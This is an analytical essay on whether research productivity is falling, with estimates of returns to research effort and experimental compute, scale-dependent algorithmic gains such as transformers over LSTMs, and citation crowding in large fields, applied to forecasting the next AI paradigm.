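Few industries have counted their researchers over several decades, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) measure research effort from spending. They divide research spending, including spending on equipment, by the average income of men with a college degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. Dividing by wages also partly adjusts for talent, because a laboratory that has to hire weaker researchers can presumably pay them less.

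The main case study in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This continuous growth rate of 35% a year stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014. Research effort at the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold over the same period, so the same percentage improvement took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The factor depends on which research is counted. It is 8 if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, 26 under a broader count, and about 350 for Intel alone, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

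Crop yields in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing an average of about 1.5% a year, while research on better seeds expanded many times over. For medicine, the economists measure output by new drugs approved or years of life saved from a disease, and use the number of clinical trials as one measure of effort. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight in the mid-1980s to just over one by 2006.

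| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | β, taking λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23× | 41× | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18× | 18× | 0.2 |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23× | 52× | 7.2 |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23× | 19× | 6.3 |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6× | 12× | 6.8 |
| Cotton (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11× | 4× | 2.5 |
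| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9× | 5× | – |
| Breast cancer (trials) | 1975–2006 | 16× | 23× | – |
| Heart disease (trials) | 1968–2011 | 24× | 25× | – |

There are exceptions. The productivity of cotton research rose slightly if the measure also includes research on pesticides and other crop protection. Cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s and less productive after that, which suggests that ideas in a young area can get easier to find before they get harder.

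The last column matters most for AI. Research productivity fell quickly in chips, yet chips have by far the lowest β in the table. The number of transistors grew 35% a year while research productivity fell 7% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, technology grew about 1.5% a year and research productivity fell about 5%, which puts β above 3. With λ at 1, the returns to research effort, r, are about 5 for chips, 0.3 for the economy and 0.14 for corn seed. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity fell so fast in chips because demand for better chips was strong enough to keep firms adding researchers. So if each AI researcher now contributes less to the growth rate than a researcher did in 2012, that alone doesn't mean the field is running out of ideas, because the same decline would be expected wherever research effort grows this fast.

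### What counts as an idea

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, is the most thorough criticism of this work. They first question the definition of an idea, which Bloom and colleagues treat as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained transistors more than a million times faster with 18 times the researchers. The chip data fit both definitions, since a steady flow of percentage improvements produces the same curve as an accelerating flow of fixed ones. Guzey and colleagues also object that the unit changes between cases. Crop yields and life expectancy both grew along roughly straight lines, yet Bloom and colleagues measured yields in percentages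 and life expectancy in years.

*Draft for comment*, an essay written for the website The Roots of Progress, has a good analogy for the same complaint. A company has five salespeople who each sell $1 million a year. The next year it has ten, each still selling $1 million, and revenue has doubled again. Dividing revenue's growth rate by the number of salespeople would suggest that their productivity had halved, and the head of sales would think that measure absurd.

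Bloom and his co-authors replied to Guzey that ideas have no natural unit, and that their question is whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. They thereby concede that their paper's title is broader than what their method measures. They add that if exponentially growing effort yields only linear growth, that strengthens their case. The right unit for a forecast depends on what the next paradigm requires. If it has to beat today's methods by some factor, percentages are the right unit and the measured decline fully applies. If it requires a certain number of separate insights, and researchers now find insights faster than they used to, the decline measured in percentages would be misleading.

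Guzey and colleagues also recalculate the 18-fold increase in research effort for chips. They reduce it to 8-fold by leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors, as Bloom and colleagues do in one of their own checks, and to fourfold by supposing that half the remaining work went into things like solar cells and sensors. If the typical researcher's ability fell from the 99.75th percentile to the 99.25th because the best people moved into software, they estimate that ideas per person fell fourfold, which cancels the remaining increase. If aging companies also became half as effective, the result is a decrease. They don't believe this result, and they consider it implausible that the number of researchers needed even stayed constant, but they use it to show how much a few assumptions can change the estimate. Weaker recruits and less effective companies are also reasons why a larger workforce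 achieves less, so a forecast of what AI companies gain by tripling their staff has to allow for both, whatever they imply about the supply of ideas.

The objection to the economy-wide figures is harder to answer. Those figures use total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and capital don't explain. Recessions, regulation and bad management all affect it, so it is a poor guide to the rate of discovery. In the United States, it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although income per person had doubled.

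*Draft for comment* argues that progress need not slow down even if ideas get harder to find, because more researchers and better tools can make up for it. It points out that if rising difficulty were the only factor, progress would have been fastest in prehistory. The argument is a fair reply to pessimists, but it holds only while research effort keeps growing.

### Does effort matter at all?

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and attribute whatever is left over to rising difficulty. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods to examine whether both exponents can be estimated from data.

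The simplest divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort. It needs very little data, but it gives only the ratio r, and gives it reliably only when both have grown exponentially for some time. Another method takes logarithms of the Jones law, which turns it into a straight-line relation:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I.

Ordinary regression can then estimate λ and β separately, as long as A never falls. A third method, maximum likelihood, adds an explicit model of chance fluctuations and finds the exponents that make the observed history most probable. If there are too few observations for that, a Bayesian analysis starts with a wide range of plausible exponents and narrows it using the available data.

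Separating λ from β is difficult because research effort and technology usually rise together. If effort and productivity both climb steadily for sixty years, this could mean that extra researchers helped a great deal while difficulty rose steeply, or that they helped only a little while difficulty hardly rose. In the American data, the correlation between effort and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of observations only about as useful as three for telling the exponents apart.

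They therefore propose a minimum test for any measure of effort: it should predict progress better than the assumption that λ = 0, under which technology improves on its own schedule and adding researchers makes no difference. They report that often no available measure passes. The American productivity data fail the test. The best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and a fit this good would turn up about 13% of the time even if effort had no influence. The estimate of r is 0.25, close to what Bloom and colleagues found, but its standard error is effectively infinite unless one assumes in advance that λ is positive.

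This means the most cited evidence on research effort can't by itself establish that more researchers brought faster progress. People who accept the estimate of r for the American economy have assumed that they did. The evidence doesn't show that research is useless either, because the count of researchers may be wrong, or the measure of output may be, as Guzey and colleagues argue.

### The jump in computer chess

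Stockfish is a better test because its developers keep unusually good records. They test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of tests per day, which is closer to experimental compute than to headcount. They measure output by converting gains in playing strength into the reduction in computing time that would have had the same effect. This gives 255 usable observations.

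Here effort does pass the test. If testing had no influence, a fit this good would occur only about four times in a thousand. The estimates are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, both with small standard errors, so r is about 0.83. The paper still calls the evidence weak, because people may run more tests when the program is improving quickly. Its authors could not find a source of variation in testing that would rule this out.

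Dividing the growth rates overstates r for Stockfish. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so this method puts r at 2.4, almost three times the correct value of 0.83. Under the Jones law with r at 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year sustains efficiency growth of only about 19% in the long run. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, partly because of one large jump and partly, it seems, because it was still in the early period when gains come easily. AI research at its present scale is also very young, so its growth rates can mislead in the same way.

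Until the jump in 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using rules that its developers wrote and tuned by hand. They then replaced much of this hand-written evaluation with a small neural network trained on example positions. The programmer Yu Nasu had introduced the design in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess, and Hisayori Noda adapted it to Stockfish. The network was fast enough for an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few pieces, so the program can update most of the network's first calculation instead of repeating it.

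The largest single advance in the series depended on an idea from people working on another game, but the measure of effort included only Fishtest's chess experiments. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of effort misses contributions from neighboring fields, while a broad one includes a lot of irrelevant work, and they find no good solution. The problem could be worse for a successor to language models, since nobody knows which neighboring field to count.

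The jump also complicated their own statistics. They fitted the model to the first 80% of the observations and tested it on the rest, choosing 80% so that the jump would fall in the first part. With an earlier cutoff, the fitted models would have given a jump of that size almost no probability, and the comparison would have favored whichever model happened to predict slightly larger fluctuations. Even the final model, which allows for jumps and was fitted to data that included this one, rarely produces another as large in simulations.

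### Estimates for AI

The records for AI itself are more limited. Erdil and colleagues use published estimates of how fast algorithms improved in two areas of AI and two older areas of software. They measure effort by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject. The two older areas in the table below are SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and linear programming, a standard method for planning and allocation problems.

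| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r (median) | r (90% interval) | λ (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 0.29–6.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 0.27–6.65 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 0.39–11.3 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 0.22–5.77 |

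Each row uses a single figure for progress, and some of these figures are rough. The one for SAT solvers combines a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling for hardware. The intervals for r are still much narrower than the starting range of about 0.03 to 37. But they depend on the Jones law, and one observation per field is not enough to check whether that law fits.

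The intervals for λ are too wide to be very informative. In computer vision, doubling the number of researchers could speed up progress by anywhere from 1.2 to 65 times. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the three authors, had already examined Bloom's question in machine learning in a 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, and concluded that research productivity was declining there too.

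Newer estimates are in the same range. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied three subfields of AI. Their central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan and colleagues describe the data as limited and the assumptions as stylized. They focus on whether r exceeds 1, the conventional test for accelerating progress under full automation, but 1 is not a threshold when the workforce is human and grows for reasons other than AI progress.

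The figures for language models suggest an r near 1. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report for GPT-2 equals a continuous growth rate of 94% a year. If research effort tripled each year, it grew at a continuous rate of 110%, and dividing 94 by 110 gives an r of 0.85. If effort grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, r is 1.2. This is the simple method that went wrong for Stockfish, and it applies recent growth in effort to a period that began in 2019. It also measures progress at the performance level of a small, old model, so it may miss improvements that help mainly at large scale.

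An r of about 1 would mean that returns to research effort are much higher in AI than in the economy as a whole, but much lower than in chips. That is encouraging as long as research effort can keep doubling or tripling.

### Why r cannot settle the question

The effect of a sudden surge in effort in its first years depends mainly on λ, which most studies assume rather than estimate. Bloom and colleagues use 1 and check their results with 3/4. GATE, a model by Epoch AI of how AI could affect economic growth, uses 0.4. Doubling effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2 at λ = 1, by 1.7 at 3/4 and by 1.3 at 0.4. The estimate for Stockfish is very close to the GATE value, but one chess program is weak evidence for such an important number.

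Suppose two hypothetical fields both have r = 1, and effort and technology in both have long grown at a continuous rate of 20% a year. One field has λ = β = 1 and the other has λ = β = 0.4. No study of past growth rates could tell them apart. Effort then rises tenfold overnight in both fields and goes on growing at 20% a year.

| | λ = β = 1 | λ = β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate increase in speed | 10× | 2.5× |
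| Lead over the old schedule after 1 year | 4.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Lead after 5 years | 9.5 years | 5.1 years |
| Lead in the long run | 11.5 years | 11.5 years |

r determines only the last row of the table, and the upper rows are the ones needed to judge whether the hiring of the past few years will bring a discovery before 2030.

One of several reasons Bloom and colleagues give for choosing λ = 1 fits AI poorly. They expect duplication and a shortage of talent to be serious if research doubles within a year, but milder if it grows gradually. In most of their cases, research effort grew by 4% to 8% a year. The frontier AI laboratories more than double their research effort annually, so by this reasoning their λ should be lower.

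Ekerdt and Wu (2023) warn that dividing spending by wages may not fully allow for weaker recruits. The correction works only if pay follows ability closely, and Guzey and colleagues give a counterexample. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned about $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976. That was about 22% more than the $20,500 or so that the average man with a college degree earned, but few people would say Wozniak was only 22% more productive.

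If recruits have been getting weaker, research effort has grown less than spending suggests. The estimates then overstate how quickly ideas became harder to find, and the true r is higher. But the next thousand recruits will also add less than the last thousand did, so a forecast based on headcount should be lower. I think this second effect matters more for the next few years, because so many companies are competing for the same small group of experienced people.

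All of these estimates also measure improvement along an already chosen path, such as fitting more transistors on a chip or reaching the same score with less compute. Guzey and colleagues note that an economist working a century earlier would have had to study mechanical gears or relays. Even a perfect estimate for relays would not have helped predict when the transistor would arrive.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that research could be getting less productive within every existing line of work and yet stay just as productive at opening new ones, if all the additional researchers had gone into the existing lines. They think this unlikely because they see no reason why the number of researchers looking for new lines would stay constant as the total grew. In AI, a possible reason is that improving language models has paid so well. If the number of people working on alternatives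 has barely grown, the Jones law for the next paradigm should use that number's growth rate, which none of these studies measures.

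## Whether experimental compute finds new architectures

Finding the next AI paradigm takes experimental compute as well as people. A laboratory might need a lot of compute to come up with a new idea, to recognize that it works, or only to exploit it once researchers agree that it works. If a lot of compute is needed only to exploit ideas, the money spent on chips since 2023 affects how quickly the next paradigm spreads but has little effect on when someone finds it.

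### What laboratories spend on experiments

AI companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, a tenth of it on final training runs. The total comes from press reports about documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from their likely size and length. For GPT-4.5, it assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for three to five and a half months.

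Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its Hailuo models, and without those models it drops to about 12%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computation is smaller than their share of spending.

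Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy what works for the leading companies. Apparently, even borrowed ideas need a good deal of testing before a company will build a model on them.

The share of this spending that goes to searching for alternatives may be small. The nine tenths at OpenAI includes basic research, but also small-scale trial runs for the next model, the production of synthetic training data, and unreleased models. Nobody outside the company can tell how much went to each.

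### What past innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured more directly how much compute new ideas took. He started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail, and listed 36 innovations used in them or their predecessors. All concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate text. For each innovation, he added up the arithmetic operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

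The table gives some of his estimates. The last column converts them into the time a single H100 would need at its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Innovation | Year | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours |
| Rotary position embedding (a way to encode word order) | 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 27 hours |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run the transformer's central calculation) | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 7 days |
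| Grouped-query attention (a version of that calculation that needs less memory) | 2023 | 2 × 10²¹ | 22 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (a rule for choosing model size and amount of data) | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | 3 years |
| Multi-head latent attention (another memory saver) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5 years |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ | 12 years |

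The transformer took the least compute to develop of the eight architecture changes in Barnett's list, although it is by far the most important. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Training Grok 4 took about twelve million times as many operations as all the work in the transformer paper.

Since then, the number of operations used to develop an innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, and hardware speed has grown 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers have also been spending more money. This doesn't show that later ideas needed more compute, because people with many chips may simply run larger experiments. Barnett finds that papers from teams with faster hardware also report more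 operations.

He then finds that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap on compute, set at either the amount used to train GPT-2 or the speed of eight H100s. This probably overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations. Most of those nine carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can test them without a full training run, though some did need a lot of hardware for a short time.

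Barnett counts only the experiments reported in successful papers, which leaves out failures. The omission would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that the transformer took little compute to find. If fifty teams had each failed with a project of the same size, their combined compute would have been about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 23 days on one H100. Barnett also leaves out later work to confirm an innovation at larger scale, which can take much more compute than the original experiments. The list contains only one change as large as a new paradigm, so it can show only that such an idea once took little compute to find.

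### Improvements that grow with scale

An idea that takes little compute to test can still be hard to judge if most of its benefit appears only at a larger scale than the test. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts a 2019 essay in which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that breakthroughs in AI have mostly come from simple methods able to use more compute. If so, a small experiment may barely show the property that makes a method succeed.

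In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had made language models more efficient to train. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablation experiments, which replace one part of a working system with an older or simpler version and measure how much performance suffers. Using a transformer with only 3.6 million weights, they compared how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

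The gains were small. Moving normalization, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range, to an earlier point in each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and rotary position embedding by 1.44. The newer activation function, a simple operation inside each layer, reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and changes to the learning-rate schedule reduced it by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Four improvements made after 2017 should together have reduced compute by a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four at once increased it by a factor of only 1.33. An old part may work worse in a modern model than it did alongside the parts it was designed for, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

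The combined gain from pre-transformer models to modern ones was 7.9-fold at this scale. The experiments didn't cover better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Adding published estimates for these three brings the gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Much of the gap closes when scale enters the comparison. Before the transformer, the standard network for text was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 20 or 30 million weights, and found that the error of both fell as a power of compute, C:

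error − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093) for transformers, and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs.

The constant 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. To match the error of an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's advantage, measured as the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, therefore grows as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

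This is a scale-dependent improvement, a change of method whose benefit grows with compute. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to about 77-fold at the compute used for a notable model in 2017 and 352-fold at the 2023 level. By contrast, the 2017 transformer and the modern one had nearly the same scaling exponent, so years of refinement made transformers somewhat better at every scale but hardly changed how quickly they improved with added compute.

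They identify one other scale-dependent change, in how compute is divided between model size and data. In 2020 an influential study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that data should grow as fast as model size, a change that gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Together with the other changes, this brings the total gain to 3,360-fold, still short of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

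If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed at a measured point. Few people have studied how to tune LSTMs for large scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But the switch to transformers and the new balance of model size and data remain the largest part of the progress accounted for across the range tested, so I trust the conclusion about scale more than any single multiplier.

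### What a cheap test can miss

A successor to language models may look no better than the transformer in a small experiment, or even look worse. Suppose its advantage also grows as C^0.28, but it only breaks even with the transformer at 10²² operations. A university team testing it at 10²⁰ would find that it needs 3.6 times as much compute as a transformer, and would probably give up. At the scale of Grok 4, the same method would need about a twentieth as much. (The break-even point is invented for the example.)

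More experimental compute could lead to earlier discoveries by making good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Larger experiments take less skill to interpret because the difference in performance is larger. The essay also cites later studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had counted it as a constant factor of two. One study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and another estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰.

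The training behind reasoning models may be another case. Reinforcement learning can strengthen correct solutions only if the model already finds some, and Forethought notes that small models trained this way level off at much lower performance than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive, since nobody has measured how the benefit changes with compute. If it is right, and reasoning models count as a new paradigm, small experiments would have underestimated that paradigm. Small experiments can also overestimate a method. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but stopped being worthwhile at high compute.

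The transformer fits this pattern less well. It needed far less compute than an LSTM even in the smallest comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues. Using eight chips, its inventors could see that it worked, but not how large its advantage would become. The best-documented case therefore supports the modest claim that a new architecture can look promising in a small test that doesn't reveal its full value. Designs that lose every small test would be harder to find in the record, because researchers rarely publish methods that did worse than the standard one.

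### Progress that came from more compute

Scale-dependence also affects how past progress should be interpreted. If the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute, a company that trains the same kind of transformer at a larger scale each year will appear to be making algorithmic progress even if it has no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. They assume that mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain over ordinary transformers, so the same series would show no improvement relative to those.

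At a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ operations, they estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in about a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. In continuous growth rates, a 22,000-fold gain is more than three times as fast as a 20-fold gain, so an estimate of r, the returns to research effort, will be more than three times as high if it uses the larger figure. Neither figure is simply right, because the transformer is worth more at large scale, but a single idea from 2017 shouldn't be counted again each time compute grows.

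This problem has less effect on the 700-fold gain behind the previous section's rough estimate for language models, because that gain is measured at fixed performance and GPT-2 was already a transformer. But Epoch AI thinks that most software progress might come from better data instead of better algorithms. If so, much of the measured return to research effort comes from collecting and filtering text, and it would be weak evidence of how fast researchers find new architectures.

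### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

A laboratory with too few chips might compensate by hiring people who design better experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how far this is possible by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage change in compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back progress. If σ is zero, a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, so an extra researcher without extra compute contributes nothing.

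The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and give 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a market-research firm, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. The basic equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p),

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and people strong substitutes.

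Whitfill and Wu then replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each computing operation became cheaper over the decade, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew faster than prices fell. The price of such an experiment also rose faster than wages, so companies should have relied more on researchers if researchers could replace experiments. The data show no sign that they did. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

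The answer depends on whether useful experiments can stay the same size or must grow with the frontier. The data hardly test the second possibility. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments per company, so the regression can only pick up changes in headcount. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Even for OpenAI in 2024 the ratio is uncertain, because Epoch AI could not establish how the company separates "training" from "research" in its accounts.

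The first estimate is also uncertain. With data only from 2020 onward, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error large enough that the true value could be 1. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89, which would make people and compute mild complements. Whitfill and Wu also treat all employees as equally useful for research and have to assume that prices drove the companies' choices. Their results, like the estimates of r, are about improving existing models, and a team looking for a new architecture might need a very different mix of people and compute.

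### How far small experiments can reach

Whitfill and Wu use a number, x, to represent how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to full-size ones. If an experiment at one thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. A laboratory that spends nine times the cost of its largest training run on experiments could then test 9,000 candidate designs instead of nine. If only full-size tests are informative and the largest runs grow as fast as the experimental budget, the laboratory can still test only nine designs, however many chips it buys. More compute would then help laboratories exploit the next paradigm, but it would not help them test more candidates for it.

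Chan and colleagues consider this question open. They point out that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments and may learn to make better ones, but that small experiments may become less informative as the gap between them and the frontier grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, does not model bottlenecks in experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Those figures would at least replace the assumption of one third with a measurement.

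The study by Gundlach and colleagues is some evidence that small experiments can reveal a great deal. Three days on eight V100s, a chip released in 2017, were enough for their final experiments to show that transformers scale better than LSTMs. They trained each design at many sizes and compared the slopes of the scaling curves, which is a better test than comparing two models at a single size. A team that did the same with a possible successor might notice its promise long before it overtook the transformer.

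But they knew which two designs to compare, and could use settings that others had spent years refining. A new method has no such settings, and if its first version is badly tuned, the slope may be wrong as well. Even careful researchers with plenty of compute can make mistakes like this. The Kaplan study underestimated the value of data, partly because its models were too small and partly because of how the team counted weights and set the learning rate. The Chinchilla study corrected the error two years later.

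## What citation records show about new ideas in large fields

Even a careful test of a new architecture changes little until other researchers notice the result and build on it. Researchers can read only so many papers a year, even if their field grows tenfold. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that a field can therefore become slower to replace its central ideas as it grows. If that is true of AI, a larger workforce could delay the next paradigm even while producing more ideas.

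### How a flood of papers could protect old ideas

One reason is that when there are too many new papers to weigh each on its merits, reviewers and readers ask instead which famous work a paper resembles. A paper that resembles none is harder to publish and less likely to be read. Researchers learn this, so they tie their work to well-known papers or drop ideas they cannot tie to any.

New ideas also compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall one at a time and the pile settles in between, a single grain can eventually start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when sand pours in quickly, many small slides run into each other and none gets far. An idea that would normally spread from reader to reader over several years may likewise stall when thousands of others are spreading at the same time.

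"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" analyzed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in 241 subjects. The papers came from the Web of Science, a database of academic publications. The study measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a given year, then compared large fields with small ones and with themselves when they were smaller.

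Citations become more concentrated as a field grows. In electrical and electronic engineering, they were distributed as follows.

| Papers per year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of each field's 50 most-cited papers with their order a year later. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. In fields of the larger size, the most-cited papers receive as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% receive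 about 17% fewer each year.

Some of this stability would appear even if readers behaved the same way in small and large fields. In a small field, the fiftieth paper on the list might collect six citations one year and four the next, and a difference of one or two is enough to change the order. In a large field the counts are much higher, so chance changes the ranking less.

A new paper is also less likely to reach the top 0.1% if many others appear in the same year. In large fields, the papers that do reach it rarely get there gradually. In a regression on papers from 1980, the median successful paper took nine years to reach the top 0.1% in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000.

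### Size, age or success

Large fields are usually also old, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out causes other than size. A young field may try many directions until one succeeds and attracts more people. The fixed set of leading papers and the growing workforce would then both be results of that success. This explanation fits AI at least as well as crowding does, since people and money followed after language models worked.

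The *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* separates the effect of a field's size from that of its age as far as the data allow. Within a subject, and allowing for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raises the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as fifteen years of aging. At that rate, the hundredfold difference in size between a field with 1,000 papers and one with 100,000 accounts for 0.18 of the 0.49 gap in their correlations, a little over a third.

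They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering, the largest field in their data. When the field publishes ten times as many papers, the same author's citations are about two percentage points more likely to go to the most-cited 1% of papers. The size of the field when an author entered it has a far smaller effect. Experienced researchers therefore change their citing habits along with everyone else, and crowding explains this more easily than a new generation with different training does.

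Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considers another possibility, that the most-cited papers describe useful methods and gain citations as more people use them. The editorial rejects this for physics, where one of the most-cited papers in a leading journal contributed to the Nobel Prize for the blue LED. The explanation works better in molecular biology, where an article describing a way to measure small quantities of protein has been the most cited every year since 1982. Chu and Evans agree that nobody would call that field stagnant. A stable list of leading papers may only mean that researchers are still using the same tools.

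### Methods that others can check

In a blog post also titled *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2021) finds the crowding argument very plausible. But he thinks tools that a single researcher or small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, can still spread fast because people have their own reasons to adopt something that works. He expects new theories to have a much harder time, since careers in large fields depend more on social dynamics than on insight.

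AI was already one of the ten largest specialized subjects in Chu and Evans's data, yet researchers still switched to deep learning after AlexNet's victory in 2012. A new architecture with a clear gain on benchmarks would probably spread in the same way. If testing it took as little compute as the transformer did, almost any laboratory could check the result within days, and many would have a strong commercial reason to do so. Crowding should do little to delay such a method.

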